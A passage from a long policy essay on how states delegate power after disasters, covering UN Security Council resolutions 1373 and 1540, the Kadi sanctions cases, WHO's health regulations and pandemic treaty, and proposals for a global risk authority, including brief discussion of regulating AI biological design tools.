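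The five permanent members negotiated among themselves from October 2003 and formally brought in the rest of the Council only in March 2004. Datan reports that China was the last of the five to agree, and did so only after the sponsors removed the word "interdict", which might have justified stopping ships. The United States resisted a monitoring committee until about two weeks before the vote.

### How the sponsors won fifteen votes

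Six states outside the Council asked for a public debate, which took place on 22 April 2004. The United Nations' *Speakers in Security Council Debate on Weapons of Mass Destruction Express Doubts* (2004) summarizes what the 36 non-members who spoke said. Most shared the fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Singapore's delegate said that one attack could physically destroy a small country, and that a treaty could take years.

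Many states objected to the method. Indonesia argued that states can take on legal obligations only voluntarily, and Iran argued that the Charter had not made the Council a global legislature. South Africa complained that the draft ignored the spread of weapons to states. Cuba feared that some powers would treat the resolution as permission to use force. This was a serious worry because the United States and the United Kingdom had used existing Council resolutions to justify invading Iraq a year earlier. Switzerland would accept lawmaking by the Council only in exceptional cases and wanted the rules to be provisional.

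Pakistan had a seat on the Council and the most to lose. It had nuclear weapons, had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and was the home of Khan's network. The sponsors revised the text three times to answer objections like these:

| What states feared | What the sponsors did |
|---|---|
| Seizure of ships at sea | Replaced "interdict" with "cooperative action" against trafficking |
| Having to obey treaties they had not joined | Limited the wording on treaties to states that are parties |
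| Punishment for past smuggling | Added "henceforth", which Pakistan took to rule out retroactive use |
| Silence about disarmament | Mentioned it in the preamble, which creates no duties |
| Damage to existing treaties and agencies | Added a paragraph protecting them |
| An open-ended monitoring body | Gave the committee at most two years |
| Use of force against states that fall short | Assured members that this would need a new Council decision |

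The Council adopted the text by 15 votes to none on 28 April. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, voted for it but said that "the Security Council cannot legislate for the world", according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004). He added that Pakistan would not accept any inspection of its nuclear facilities.

The resolution defines a "non-State actor" as a person or body not acting under a state's lawful authority. Datan doubts that this clearly covers Khan, whose business was so closely tied to the Pakistani state that it was hard to tell where official authority ended.

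### Many reports, few consequences

By October 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members had filed at least one report on resolution 1540, according to the 1540 Committee (2025), which monitors it. Only 39 had drawn up a voluntary plan to carry it out. In the previous year the committee received just five requests for help, although 46 states and 20 organizations were offering it. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) adds that 157 states have named an official for the committee to contact.

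These figures don't show how many states comply. The 1540 Committee keeps a table for each country of the laws and controls it has found, but describes these tables as "not a tool for measuring compliance". An entry may show that a law exists but not whether anyone enforces it. Some states did change their laws. Malaysia, where Khan's centrifuge parts came from, passed a comprehensive export-control law in 2010, six years after the Council ordered every state to have such controls. The Council had not penalized Malaysia for the delay.

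Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) predicted that the resolution's effect would depend largely on the committee and the states supporting it. The committee has been weak. All fifteen Council members sit on it and it works by consensus, so every member, elected or permanent, has something like a veto. In March 2026 it had no chair, because Council members could not agree on who should lead their various committees, and only six of its nine expert posts were filled. The United States wants the experts to work more freely, while Russia wants the committee to direct them strictly. The United States also complains that one member's opposition has kept the experts away from regional meetings.

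The committee's mandate was originally limited to two years, but the Council has kept renewing it, most recently in 2022 for ten years. The short mandate made the committee easier to accept in 2004, and members later found it easier to extend the committee than to replace it with a treaty. States have therefore been subject to these "exceptional" rules for more than two decades, and the committee still has no power to inspect or punish.

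The Council used its authority under Chapter VII to set standards, and its committees collect information. It did not give anyone the power to inspect without consent or formally judge a violation, which are the steps on the ladder of powers that would connect a rule to a penalty.

### May the Council make law?

The day before the vote on resolution 1540, India's ambassador protested in writing that the Council was assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers" that the Charter had not envisaged (Nambiar, 2004, *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*). He wrote that India would not accept outside rules on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction if they conflicted with its constitution or national interests.

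Opponents of Council legislation argue that the founders gave the Council emergency powers to deal with particular conflicts, and meant general law to come from treaties, which each state can refuse. They add that fifteen governments cannot represent all the others, and that five of the fifteen can veto any rule that might be used against them. Pakistan made this last point about nuclear disarmament, where the states with the veto are also the ones with disarmament duties.

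Supporters rely on the Charter's text, which does not require a threat to the peace to come from a particular country. In 1995 judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples, so the Council could create a court under that article. They also observed that the United Nations has no legislature in the technical sense. The German lawyer Stefan Talmon argued in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005) that the Council may impose general obligations, but only within limits. For example, the obligations must have a real link to a threat to the peace.

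The sponsors of resolution 1540 mostly avoided the word "legislate". France's ambassador said that the Council was setting goals and leaving each state to choose its own laws and penalties. Spain, another sponsor, said that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community", and thought it should therefore act by consensus. Spain's description seems more accurate, because states must outlaw private weapons dealing and can choose only how to do so. Still, the supporters have the better reading of the Charter. The objection about representation is political, and it matters in practice because the Council depends on national parliaments and police to carry out its orders.

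### The Kadi cases

Resolution 1373 leaves it to governments to identify terrorists. The Council also keeps its own list, under a 1999 resolution that originally targeted the Taliban, then Afghanistan's rulers. In October 2001 a Council committee added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on suspicion of financing al-Qaeda. Every state then had to freeze his assets. Nobody had given him a hearing or shown him the evidence, and he could not appeal to any court at the United Nations.

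Kadi sued in the European Union's courts because the EU had passed its own regulation to freeze his money. He lost in 2005, when the lower court held that it could barely review measures that the Council had required. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It held that an EU regulation must respect fundamental rights even when it implements a Council resolution, and that this one had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to judicial review and to property. The court did not claim any power over the Council itself. It gave the EU three months to remedy these violations.

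The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the accusations and kept his assets frozen. He sued again and won in 2010, and in July 2013 the European Court of Justice upheld that judgment because there was not enough evidence for any of the accusations. After these rulings, European governments were still required by the Charter to freeze the assets of people on the list, but their own courts might forbid it.

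The Council responded in December 2009 by creating an ombudsperson, an independent official who investigates requests from people who want to come off the list. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, took up the post in 2010. At first a name came off only if every member of the committee agreed. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless every member agrees to keep it or one member refers the case to the Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012 after the ombudsperson reviewed his case.

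This is a considerable concession from a body that answers to no court. In the ombudsperson's first decade, neither the committee nor the Council overturned a recommendation to remove someone from the list. But governments may withhold secret evidence, and the office handles only the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list. People on other UN sanctions lists have a much weaker procedure. In its 2013 judgment, the European court still did not consider the Council's process a substitute for judicial protection.

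### Why the permanent members agreed

Resolutions 1373 and 1540 required the five permanent members to give up very little. The rules targeted groups that all five already regarded as enemies, and the definition of a non-state actor left their own arsenals outside the rules. In the invented calculation for a leading state, the advantage it gives up would be zero, so the September 11 attacks could raise the perceived risk without also raising what the state would lose by agreeing.

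The duties also resembled laws the five permanent members already had. Bush had signed an order freezing terrorists' assets five days before the Council adopted resolution 1373. During the 2004 debate, a British diplomat said that states with strong laws might not need any new measures. Resolution 1540 also bound the permanent members, as the United Kingdom stressed, but most of the new work fell on countries without export controls or the staff to run them.

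### A resolution on biological tools or AI

Resolution 1540 already covers part of the danger from biological design tools, which are AI models that propose new proteins or genetic sequences. It requires states to prohibit private groups from developing biological weapons by any method, including with AI. States must also control technology, but only if an international arrangement or a national control list mentions it, so they need not restrict a model that is on no such list.

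A new resolution could close this gap, but it would need a workable way to distinguish dangerous models from ordinary ones. The drafters of resolution 1540 could rely on lists of weapons materials that governments had spent decades compiling. A list of AI models would soon be out of date, so some body would have to revise it, and the permanent members would have to trust that body or keep a veto over each change. The rules would also have to apply before a developer published a model, since a government cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. If the Council sanctioned named companies or researchers, the Kadi judgments suggest that those targeted would need a fair way to challenge the sanctions.

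The votes would depend on how far the resolution reached:

| Main duty on states | Likely support in the Council |
|---|---|
| Punish terrorists who use AI to make weapons | All five permanent members could probably accept it, since it adds little to resolution 1540 |
| Make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and license the riskiest biological tools | Possible if the five already do this at home, though developing countries may fear losing access to medical technology |
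| Limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build | It would probably lack the United States and China, where the leading developers are, and either can veto it |

The third version would lose the feature that made the earlier resolutions acceptable, because AI companies, though private, are lawful businesses that their governments value for economic and military reasons. An American official told the Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. Elected members matter too, because a resolution fails if any seven of the Council's fifteen members decline to support it.

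A terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen would be the closest parallel to September 11, and it might produce a resolution on biological tools within weeks. An accident caused by a leading AI company's own system could be just as deadly, but a resolution would then place new duties on that company's home government, which might well be able to veto it.

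## From 2003: epidemics and the World Health Organization

Within weeks of the September 11 attacks, the Security Council bound every state to new rules. Epidemics can kill far more people than those attacks did, and they recur often enough to provide repeated evidence of what powers governments will give up after a disaster. Any new power would probably go to the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN agency for health, founded in 1948. Its members meet in the World Health Assembly, where each has one vote and none has a veto.

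### SARS and the outbreak China hid

In November 2002 people in China's Guangdong province began to fall ill with a new kind of pneumonia, later named SARS. China had no duty to report the outbreak, because international rules then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO picked up rumours online, and China confirmed 305 cases in February 2003. Later that month an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

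WHO then went beyond its written powers. Its Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, publicly criticized China for withholding information, and the agency advised people to postpone trips to places such as Hong Kong, Beijing and Toronto. Canada protested, and WHO withdrew the advice on Toronto within a week. In April a Chinese army surgeon revealed that officials were hiding cases in Beijing, and the government dismissed its health minister and the city's mayor. Isolation and quarantine had stopped the disease by July, after about 8,100 known cases and 774 deaths.

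Governments had been revising the old rules slowly since 1995. After SARS they finished within two years, and the Assembly adopted the International Health Regulations on 23 May 2005. WHO's constitution makes such regulations binding on every member that does not reject them by a deadline, so states did not have to ratify them. No state rejected them, although India and the United States entered reservations. The regulations took effect in June 2007.

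### What the Regulations changed

WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) apply to any dangerous outbreak, including one of an unknown disease. Officials ask four questions about it:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is it likely to spread to other countries?
- Is it likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment.

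WHO may also act on unofficial reports, such as those from doctors or journalists. It asks the government concerned to confirm them, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government then refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO can share what it knows with other states, so a government can no longer count on hiding an outbreak by saying nothing.

The Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting a committee of experts, even if the affected state objects. The experts only advise, and in July 2022 the current Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although nine of the fifteen committee members were against it. A declaration allows WHO to recommend measures on travel, trade and treatment, but states do not have to follow them.

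States kept the powers that would have been harder to give up. WHO cannot enter a country without its consent or penalize a government that hides an outbreak. Disputes go to arbitration only if the states involved agree. The Director-General may judge how dangerous an outbreak is, which is a lesser power than judging whether a state has broken the rules.

### Punished for reporting

The Regulations were meant as a bargain in which states would report outbreaks promptly and other states would not overreact. As Taylor and Yamin (2020) explain, governments may go beyond WHO's advice only if their measures meet the conditions in Article 43, which requires them to rest on scientific evidence and restrict travel and trade no more than reasonable alternatives would. WHO can ask a government to reconsider its measures, but can't force it to.

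Governments broke their side of the bargain in the first declared emergency, in 2009, when a new influenza virus spread from North America. Several countries banned pork imports, although people were not catching the disease from pork. In 2014 Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the West African countries with Ebola. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of governments cut off flights within days, and South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for good science.

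The same thing has happened during the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2026. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the country's toll by 17 November as 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths. Neighbouring Uganda found and reported its cases quickly, but the United States, Canada and the United Arab Emirates still banned travellers from there. A Ugandan health official said blanket restrictions "undermine confidence in countries that report outbreaks openly", according to BSS's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026). Tedros called the restrictions unnecessary, as allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reports.

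In October, Uganda barred travellers who had been in the Congo from changing planes at its airports, after two infected people had passed through on their way to Kenya and Nigeria (Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026)). Saudi Arabia then restricted travel from Kenya. The African Union's health agency protested that an imported case alone does not justify such measures (allAfrica's *Africa CDC Stands With Kenya* (2026)).

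These restrictions are easier to defend for the Congo than for Uganda. The Congo has thousands of cases of a disease with no approved vaccine, so a government can reasonably worry about people arriving from there. Uganda had 20 cases and ended its outbreak in August.

Travel bans can give a government a reason to hide an outbreak. Suppose the bans would cost a country 100, and a hidden outbreak has a 30 percent chance of dying out before anyone abroad notices. Reporting costs 100, while hiding costs 70 on average. For reporting to cost less, other states would have to add a penalty of more than about 43 when they discover a hidden outbreak, since 70 percent of 143 is roughly 100. The Regulations contain no such penalty. Many governments report anyway, probably because they also care about saving lives and getting foreign help.

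### COVID-19 and access to Wuhan

On 31 December 2019 WHO's staff noticed a public statement about pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China. The next day they asked China to confirm it, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then or soon after, but a team in Shanghai was the first to publish a sequence, on 11 January, and did so without official permission. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency on 30 January and advised against travel restrictions. The United States announced a ban on most travellers from China the next day. China criticized the ban, then closed its own borders to nearly all foreigners in March.

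No state took China to arbitration. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry, and its prime minister, Scott Morrison, suggested giving WHO powers like those of weapons inspectors. The next month China put tariffs of about 80 percent on Australian barley, officially because Australia was selling it too cheaply. The Assembly asked WHO to look for the origin of the virus, but the search still depended on China's consent.

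An international team reached Wuhan in January 2021, a year after the outbreak, and spent half of its four weeks in quarantine. It asked for the records of 174 early patients but received only summaries. In July Tedros proposed a second phase that would include audits of Wuhan's laboratories. China refused. In June 2025 WHO's scientific advisers reported that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source, but that they could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the data they needed.

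### How inspectors and sanctions fell away

In May 2021, an independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, the former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, recommended that WHO be able to investigate outbreaks at short notice and publish its findings without a government's approval. Germany's health minister, Jens Spahn, suggested sanctions for states that withheld information, and WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the idea was worth exploring.

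No government put forward a treaty text that came close to this. In January 2022 the United States proposed that states make reasonable efforts to give WHO's experts short-term access to outbreak sites, and explain any refusal. Even that was notable, because the United States had rejected random visits to biological laboratories in 2001. But African governments wanted any new duties to come in a package with access to vaccines, and China and Russia did not want to admit investigators. The 2022 Assembly agreed only that future amendments would take effect sooner.

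States then proposed more than 300 changes to the Regulations. WHO's *Reference document* (2023) lists them alongside the advice of an expert committee. One proposal would have deleted the word "non-binding" from the definition of WHO's recommendations, and another would have committed states to following them. States adopted neither change, but opponents of WHO kept quoting both for years.

### Two new agreements

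The Assembly adopted a much milder set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. They create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a mechanism to help poorer countries find money for disease control. They also set up a committee of states that supports implementation but has no power to punish. The resolution requires the committee to meet within a year of the amendments taking effect. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for states that had not opted out. The United States had rejected them in July. Other states, including Israel and Italy, also rejected them.

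The Pandemic Agreement is a separate treaty, which European leaders had promoted since late 2020. Slovakia, whose prime minister opposed it, demanded a vote in committee on 19 May 2025. The committee voted 124 to none in favour, and eleven countries abstained, including Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy and Poland. The full Assembly adopted the treaty by consensus the next day. It commits governments to strengthen disease surveillance, protect health workers and share technology, though mostly in flexible terms.

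Under one clause, WHO's secretariat has no authority to direct or change a country's laws or policies. In particular, WHO cannot make a state ban or admit travellers, require vaccinations or impose lockdowns, which were the measures that worried people most.

Unlike the Regulations, the agreement binds only states that ratify it. It needs 60 ratifications to take effect and has none as of December 2026. States cannot even sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them (allAfrica, 2026).

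### The unfinished annex

Scientists need samples and genetic sequences of a new virus to make vaccines, and the countries that supply them want a guaranteed share of the products. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because it expected companies to turn them into vaccines it could not afford. A voluntary WHO framework for influenza followed in 2011, but it covers no other disease. During COVID-19, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply.

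Under the Pandemic Agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, medicines and tests available to WHO as they produced them, with at least 10 percent of production free of charge. Governments disagree about when these obligations should begin and who should control the data. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares the two main proposals:

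| | African countries' model | European Union's model |
|---|---|---|
| Where samples and data are held | With the country or region that supplies them | In existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
| When users accept binding terms | From the start | Depending on the type of access |
| Main worry | Companies take the data and share nothing | Strict contracts slow research and drive users elsewhere |

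The talks have also reopened debate over the duty to report. Many rich countries want states to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Other countries want to assess the risk first, because a virus found in remote wildlife may not yet threaten anyone. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, quotes a delegate from a developing country who would not accept a duty to share samples while rich countries resisted sharing benefits early in an outbreak.

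In May 2026 the Assembly gave negotiators another year. Their November session ended without an agreement, but they again promised to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that African countries still insisted that neither access nor benefits could come first.

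### The United States leaves

President Trump first announced that the United States would leave WHO in 2020, accusing it of helping China mislead the world. President Biden cancelled the withdrawal. Trump ordered it again on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave with one year's notice.

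The loss of its largest donor led the agency to cut its core budget for 2026–2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and 2,371 of its 9,401 staff left within half a year, according to Lin (2026), writing for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. China now pays the largest membership fee, but its voluntary donations were still low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

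Washington has also stayed out of the Pandemic Agreement. Instead it seeks deals with individual African governments, offering health aid and asking for access to samples, among other things. On 12 October 2026 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to 3, with two abstentions. The United States, Argentina and Israel voted against it. According to allAfrica, the American delegate had objected to "divisive ideologies that lack definitional consensus" and to references to the annex talks.

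### The sovereignty objection

People who oppose giving WHO more power argue that only leaders whom citizens can remove should make decisions as serious as closing schools, restricting movement or requiring vaccination. Voters cannot remove the Director-General. The Regulations also bind a country unless its government objects in time, so a parliament may never vote on them. When the American government rejected the amendments, it complained about the lack of public input and warned that WHO could use them to order lockdowns. Critics add that WHO praised China's openness in January 2020 and should not get more authority over future pandemics after misjudging the last one.

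The warning about lockdowns misreads the amendments, which leave WHO's recommendations non-binding. States can also opt out, as the United States did. The complaint about parliaments is stronger, because the Regulations count a state as consenting if it does not object by the deadline, and a small health ministry may miss a deadline that the United States would not. Governments could meet this objection by putting amendments to their own parliaments before the deadline.

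Defenders of stronger rules can also appeal to sovereignty. A government that hides an outbreak takes away its neighbours' chance to protect their people, and those people cannot vote that government out either. This is a good reason to require governments to report outbreaks, and perhaps to let investigators in, but it does not justify letting WHO decide whether a country closes its schools. Much of the public debate failed to separate the power to require reports or inspections from the power to decide domestic measures, which made it easier to reject both.

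### Did millions of deaths strengthen the rules?

Death tolls are a poor guide to how much authority states have given WHO:

| Epidemic | Deaths | What states agreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2002–2003 | 774 | Duty to report any dangerous outbreak, use of unofficial reports, power to declare emergencies |
| Influenza, 2009–2010 | Roughly 150,000 to 575,000 | The 2011 influenza framework, already under negotiation |
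| Ebola in West Africa, 2014–2016 | About 11,300 | An emergency programme and fund within WHO, and voluntary reviews of national preparedness |
| COVID-19 | About 15 million by the end of 2021, by WHO's estimate | The 2024 amendments, and a treaty not yet open for signature |

The pandemic led to real changes in the rules, but these are mostly new standards and promises of help, and WHO has about the same level of power as it did after SARS. Almost every state accepted the amendments, including some that deeply distrust each other, and 124 governments voted for a treaty while the largest donor was withdrawing. Poorer countries also gained a stronger claim to money and vaccines, which may make them readier to report outbreaks.

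Blame explains much of the difference. After SARS, China had already dismissed the officials responsible and could repair its reputation by accepting better rules. After COVID-19, investigators might have found evidence that China was responsible for millions of deaths, and American politicians were already demanding compensation. China, whose consent mattered most, therefore had more to lose from inspection. Many voters in other countries then also turned against WHO out of anger at lockdowns, although WHO had ordered none.

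The backlash cannot be the whole explanation, because the American proposal on access had stalled in 2022, when the United States still supported WHO. SARS was also an easier starting point, because Brundtland had already used unofficial reports and issued travel warnings before states wrote those powers down, and the outbreak had ended quickly enough for the experiment to look like a success. WHO had no comparable success with inspections to build on in 2021, since China had refused the access WHO requested.

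## From 2019: proposals for a world risk authority and UN reform

Governments have usually delegated power over one danger at a time, after it had done harm. Some writers want an authority that could also handle dangers that haven't yet appeared. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument for one in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He thinks a future invention could be too dangerous for a world of sovereign states, and that the means of controlling it might have to exist before anyone invents it.

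### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew that before physicists did the research.

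His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
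- People and governments have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes four ways it could come true:

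| Type | How the disaster happens | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Home-made atomic bombs | Very close policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a destructive technology | A nuclear war that whoever strikes first would survive | An authority over states |
| 2b | Very many people each do a little harm for their own benefit | Global warming several times worse than the real one | An authority that makes every state do its part |
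| 0 | People use a technology in good faith and miss a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if others are cautious too |

His most alarming proposal responds to Type 1. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people. Dissuading half of them would help little, because nobody knows how destructive the next weapon will be. Suppose ruining civilization takes between 1 and 10,000 attackers, and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely. Cutting the number of attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would then lower the chance of ruin only from about 98 percent to 90 percent.

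The alternative is to catch nearly all of them in time. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI watches for suspicious behaviour and alerts human officers. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. A single country that refused to police its citizens could endanger everyone else, so he thinks some dangers would require both close policing and a global authority that could make reluctant states carry it out. Against a type 2a danger, the authority could order states to dismantle their weapons and inspect as intrusively as necessary, and it might keep its own nuclear arsenal.

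He doubts that governments could wait for the danger to become obvious. International agreements can take decades, but a blogger could publish a simple recipe for mass destruction in an afternoon. Throughout the Cold War, the superpowers acknowledged the risk of nuclear war but removed only part of it.

The argument explains why a strong authority would be desirable but gives little reason to expect one. Bostrom deliberately leaves most of the difficulties and drawbacks to others. Niebuhr's 1949 complaint, that needing a world government does not make one possible, applies here too. Bostrom also concedes that one dominant superpower could serve his purposes by imposing its will in an emergency. That would be unlikely to persuade a government to disarm unless it expected to be that superpower.

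### Two earlier plans

In 1958 two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, published *World Peace Through World Law*, which rewrote the UN Charter article by article. They wanted every country to disband its armed forces over about a decade, under inspection, while the United Nations built up a force of several hundred thousand. An executive council without a veto would replace the Security Council, populous countries would get more votes in the Assembly, and membership would be permanent. The UN would have great power, but only in matters of war and peace.

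Governments briefly used similar language. In September 1961 American and Soviet negotiators agreed on principles for complete disarmament, including a UN peace force. But the Soviet Union would let inspectors verify only the weapons that each side destroyed. The United States also wanted inspectors to count the weapons each side kept, which the Soviets regarded as spying. The two sides never agreed on a treaty.

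The Russian writer Alexey Turchin has tried to compare every general method of preventing human extinction. *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (Turchin 2018) describes "something like a super United Nations". States would build it in stages, starting with joint research, moving on to international law and then a global risk prevention authority, and finally using advanced technology to control other technologies. In his earlier *plan of action to prevent human extinction risks*, Turchin gave international control a 10 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise be certain, though he did not calculate this figure. He gave the same odds to two rival approaches, decentralized monitoring and a benevolent AI.

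Turchin's chart, *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks*, also includes the entry "A smaller catastrophe could help unite humanity". He classes deliberately causing one as a "bad plan", which would make things worse. It would harm people, and a government caught doing it would also destroy the trust that an authority needs.

### A tyranny with no outside

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known case against world government in his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*. He argued that past totalitarian states ended partly because their leaders died and milder successors took over, and partly because people could see that life was better in freer countries. A world government would have no freer neighbours, and surveillance and longer lifespans might also solve the problem of succession.

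Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if only one remained. These are guesses, but they imply that if lasting tyranny is as bad as the catastrophe a single world state is meant to prevent, that state would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 25 percentage points to be worth having. People could believe in a reduction that large if they accept Bostrom's hypothesis, but not if they think black balls are rare.

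Bostrom accepts much of this criticism. He writes that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end for good. He replies that engineers could design a surveillance system that requires several independent parties to approve each use, and that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. He admits that people might not manage this in practice.

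Caplan's objection is much stronger against some powers than others. An agency that counts uranium cannot ban an opposition party, but universal surveillance could help a government do that, and it might also drive more people towards violence. Bostrom needs such surveillance mainly for type 1 dangers. For dangers that come from states, inspectors at known plants might be enough. Caplan's figures are for a single world state, so they are of little use in judging such inspections.

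A more familiar danger is that great powers will control the authority and exempt themselves, as they did in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Turchin adds that large institutions tend to be bad at prediction and so use too much force, because they miss the chance to act early, when less force is needed.

### One authority or many

One answer to these objections is to have many bodies with overlapping tasks. Robert Keohane and the political scientist David Victor argued in 2011 that a loose set of climate institutions could adapt more easily than a single comprehensive treaty and let willing countries start without the rest. Overlap also provides a backup. After Russia's vetoes in 2017 ended the UN investigation of chemical attacks in Syria, members of the chemical weapons agency took over assigning blame.

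The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti and the political scientist George Downs had warned in 2007 that powerful states benefit from this kind of fragmentation. They can take each issue to the body where they have the most influence, or create a new one, while weaker states find it harder to form lasting alliances. Separate bodies can also all lack the same power. The nuclear, chemical and health agencies all have investigators, but none of them can inspect a suspected biological weapons laboratory without the host government's consent.

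Most dangers could be managed tolerably well even if a few countries didn't join. The Montreal Protocol worked for years before every country had joined. But overlapping bodies are much less reassuring against a pathogen that one laboratory could use to kill millions, because the laboratory might be in a country that none of them covers.

### The emergency platform

UN officials have asked for far less than Clark and Sohn did. In March 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" for crises that hit many countries and sectors at once, such as a pandemic, a biological attack or a collapse of the internet. The United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) describes the platform as a set of procedures with no permanent staff. The General Assembly would give the Secretary-General standing authority to start it after consulting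 the Assembly's president, the governments concerned and others.

The Secretary-General could then bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies, and ask them for specific commitments. The platform would run for a limited time, which the Secretary-General could extend. It would "fully respect" sovereignty and leave each state with primary responsibility for people on its territory. On the ladder of powers, it would mostly collect information. Participants would be expected to answer for their commitments, but Guterres proposed no penalties.

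Member states wanted to know who would decide that an emergency had begun, and who would pay. The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (2024) reports that criticism often led to changes in the text. By the third draft of the Pact for the Future, a declaration leaders were preparing for a September 2024 summit, the Secretary-General would only write procedures for states to consider. The German commentator Norbert Häring quoted this draft in an article whose title gives an idea of the opposition, *UN Secretary-General is asking for authority to call a global emergency*.

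The final text does not mention platforms. Under the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, the Secretary-General may "consider approaches" to strengthening the response to global shocks, "within existing authorities and in consultation with Member States". By mid-2025, officials had set up a task team and written a short paper, and they planned to consult governments late that year.

Some governments objected even to this. At the summit Russia, speaking also for Belarus and Nicaragua, proposed an amendment based on non-interference in internal affairs, according to the United Nations meeting record. The Assembly voted by 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, and then adopted the Pact without a vote. The reform that followed COVID-19 at UN headquarters did not give the Secretary-General standing authority even to call a meeting.

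### Attempts to limit the veto and reopen the Charter

In the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024), states promised to "intensify efforts to reach an agreement on the future of the veto", including talks about limiting its use, but set no deadline. They also promised to respect the Charter's existing rule on when a party to a dispute must abstain.

Two voluntary campaigns have gone further. In 2015 France and Mexico asked the permanent members not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocities, and a group of smaller states drew up a code of conduct with a similar aim. More than 100 states have supported each. France and the United Kingdom, which had not used the veto for decades, signed the code, but China, Russia and the United States have not. In September 2022 President Biden told the Assembly that permanent members should use the veto only in rare, extraordinary situations.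 From October 2023 the United States vetoed several resolutions on the war in Gaza. The campaigns concern genocide and other atrocities, so they would not cover a state secretly building a dangerous weapon.

Other reformers want a conference to review the whole Charter. The Assembly decided in 1955 to hold one "at an appropriate time" and created a committee to choose the date, but the committee never chose one. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil revived the idea in September 2024, arguing that countries should not wait for another tragedy on the scale of the Second World War before rebuilding global governance. That year the Global Governance Forum, a campaign group, published a complete draft of a second Charter.

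Campaigners hope that a large majority at a conference would make it embarrassing for the permanent members to refuse an amendment. Opponents worry that governments would use the conference to weaken parts of the Charter that protect small states, such as the ban on using force. Both sides may be overestimating what a conference could do, since the permanent members could block either kind of amendment.

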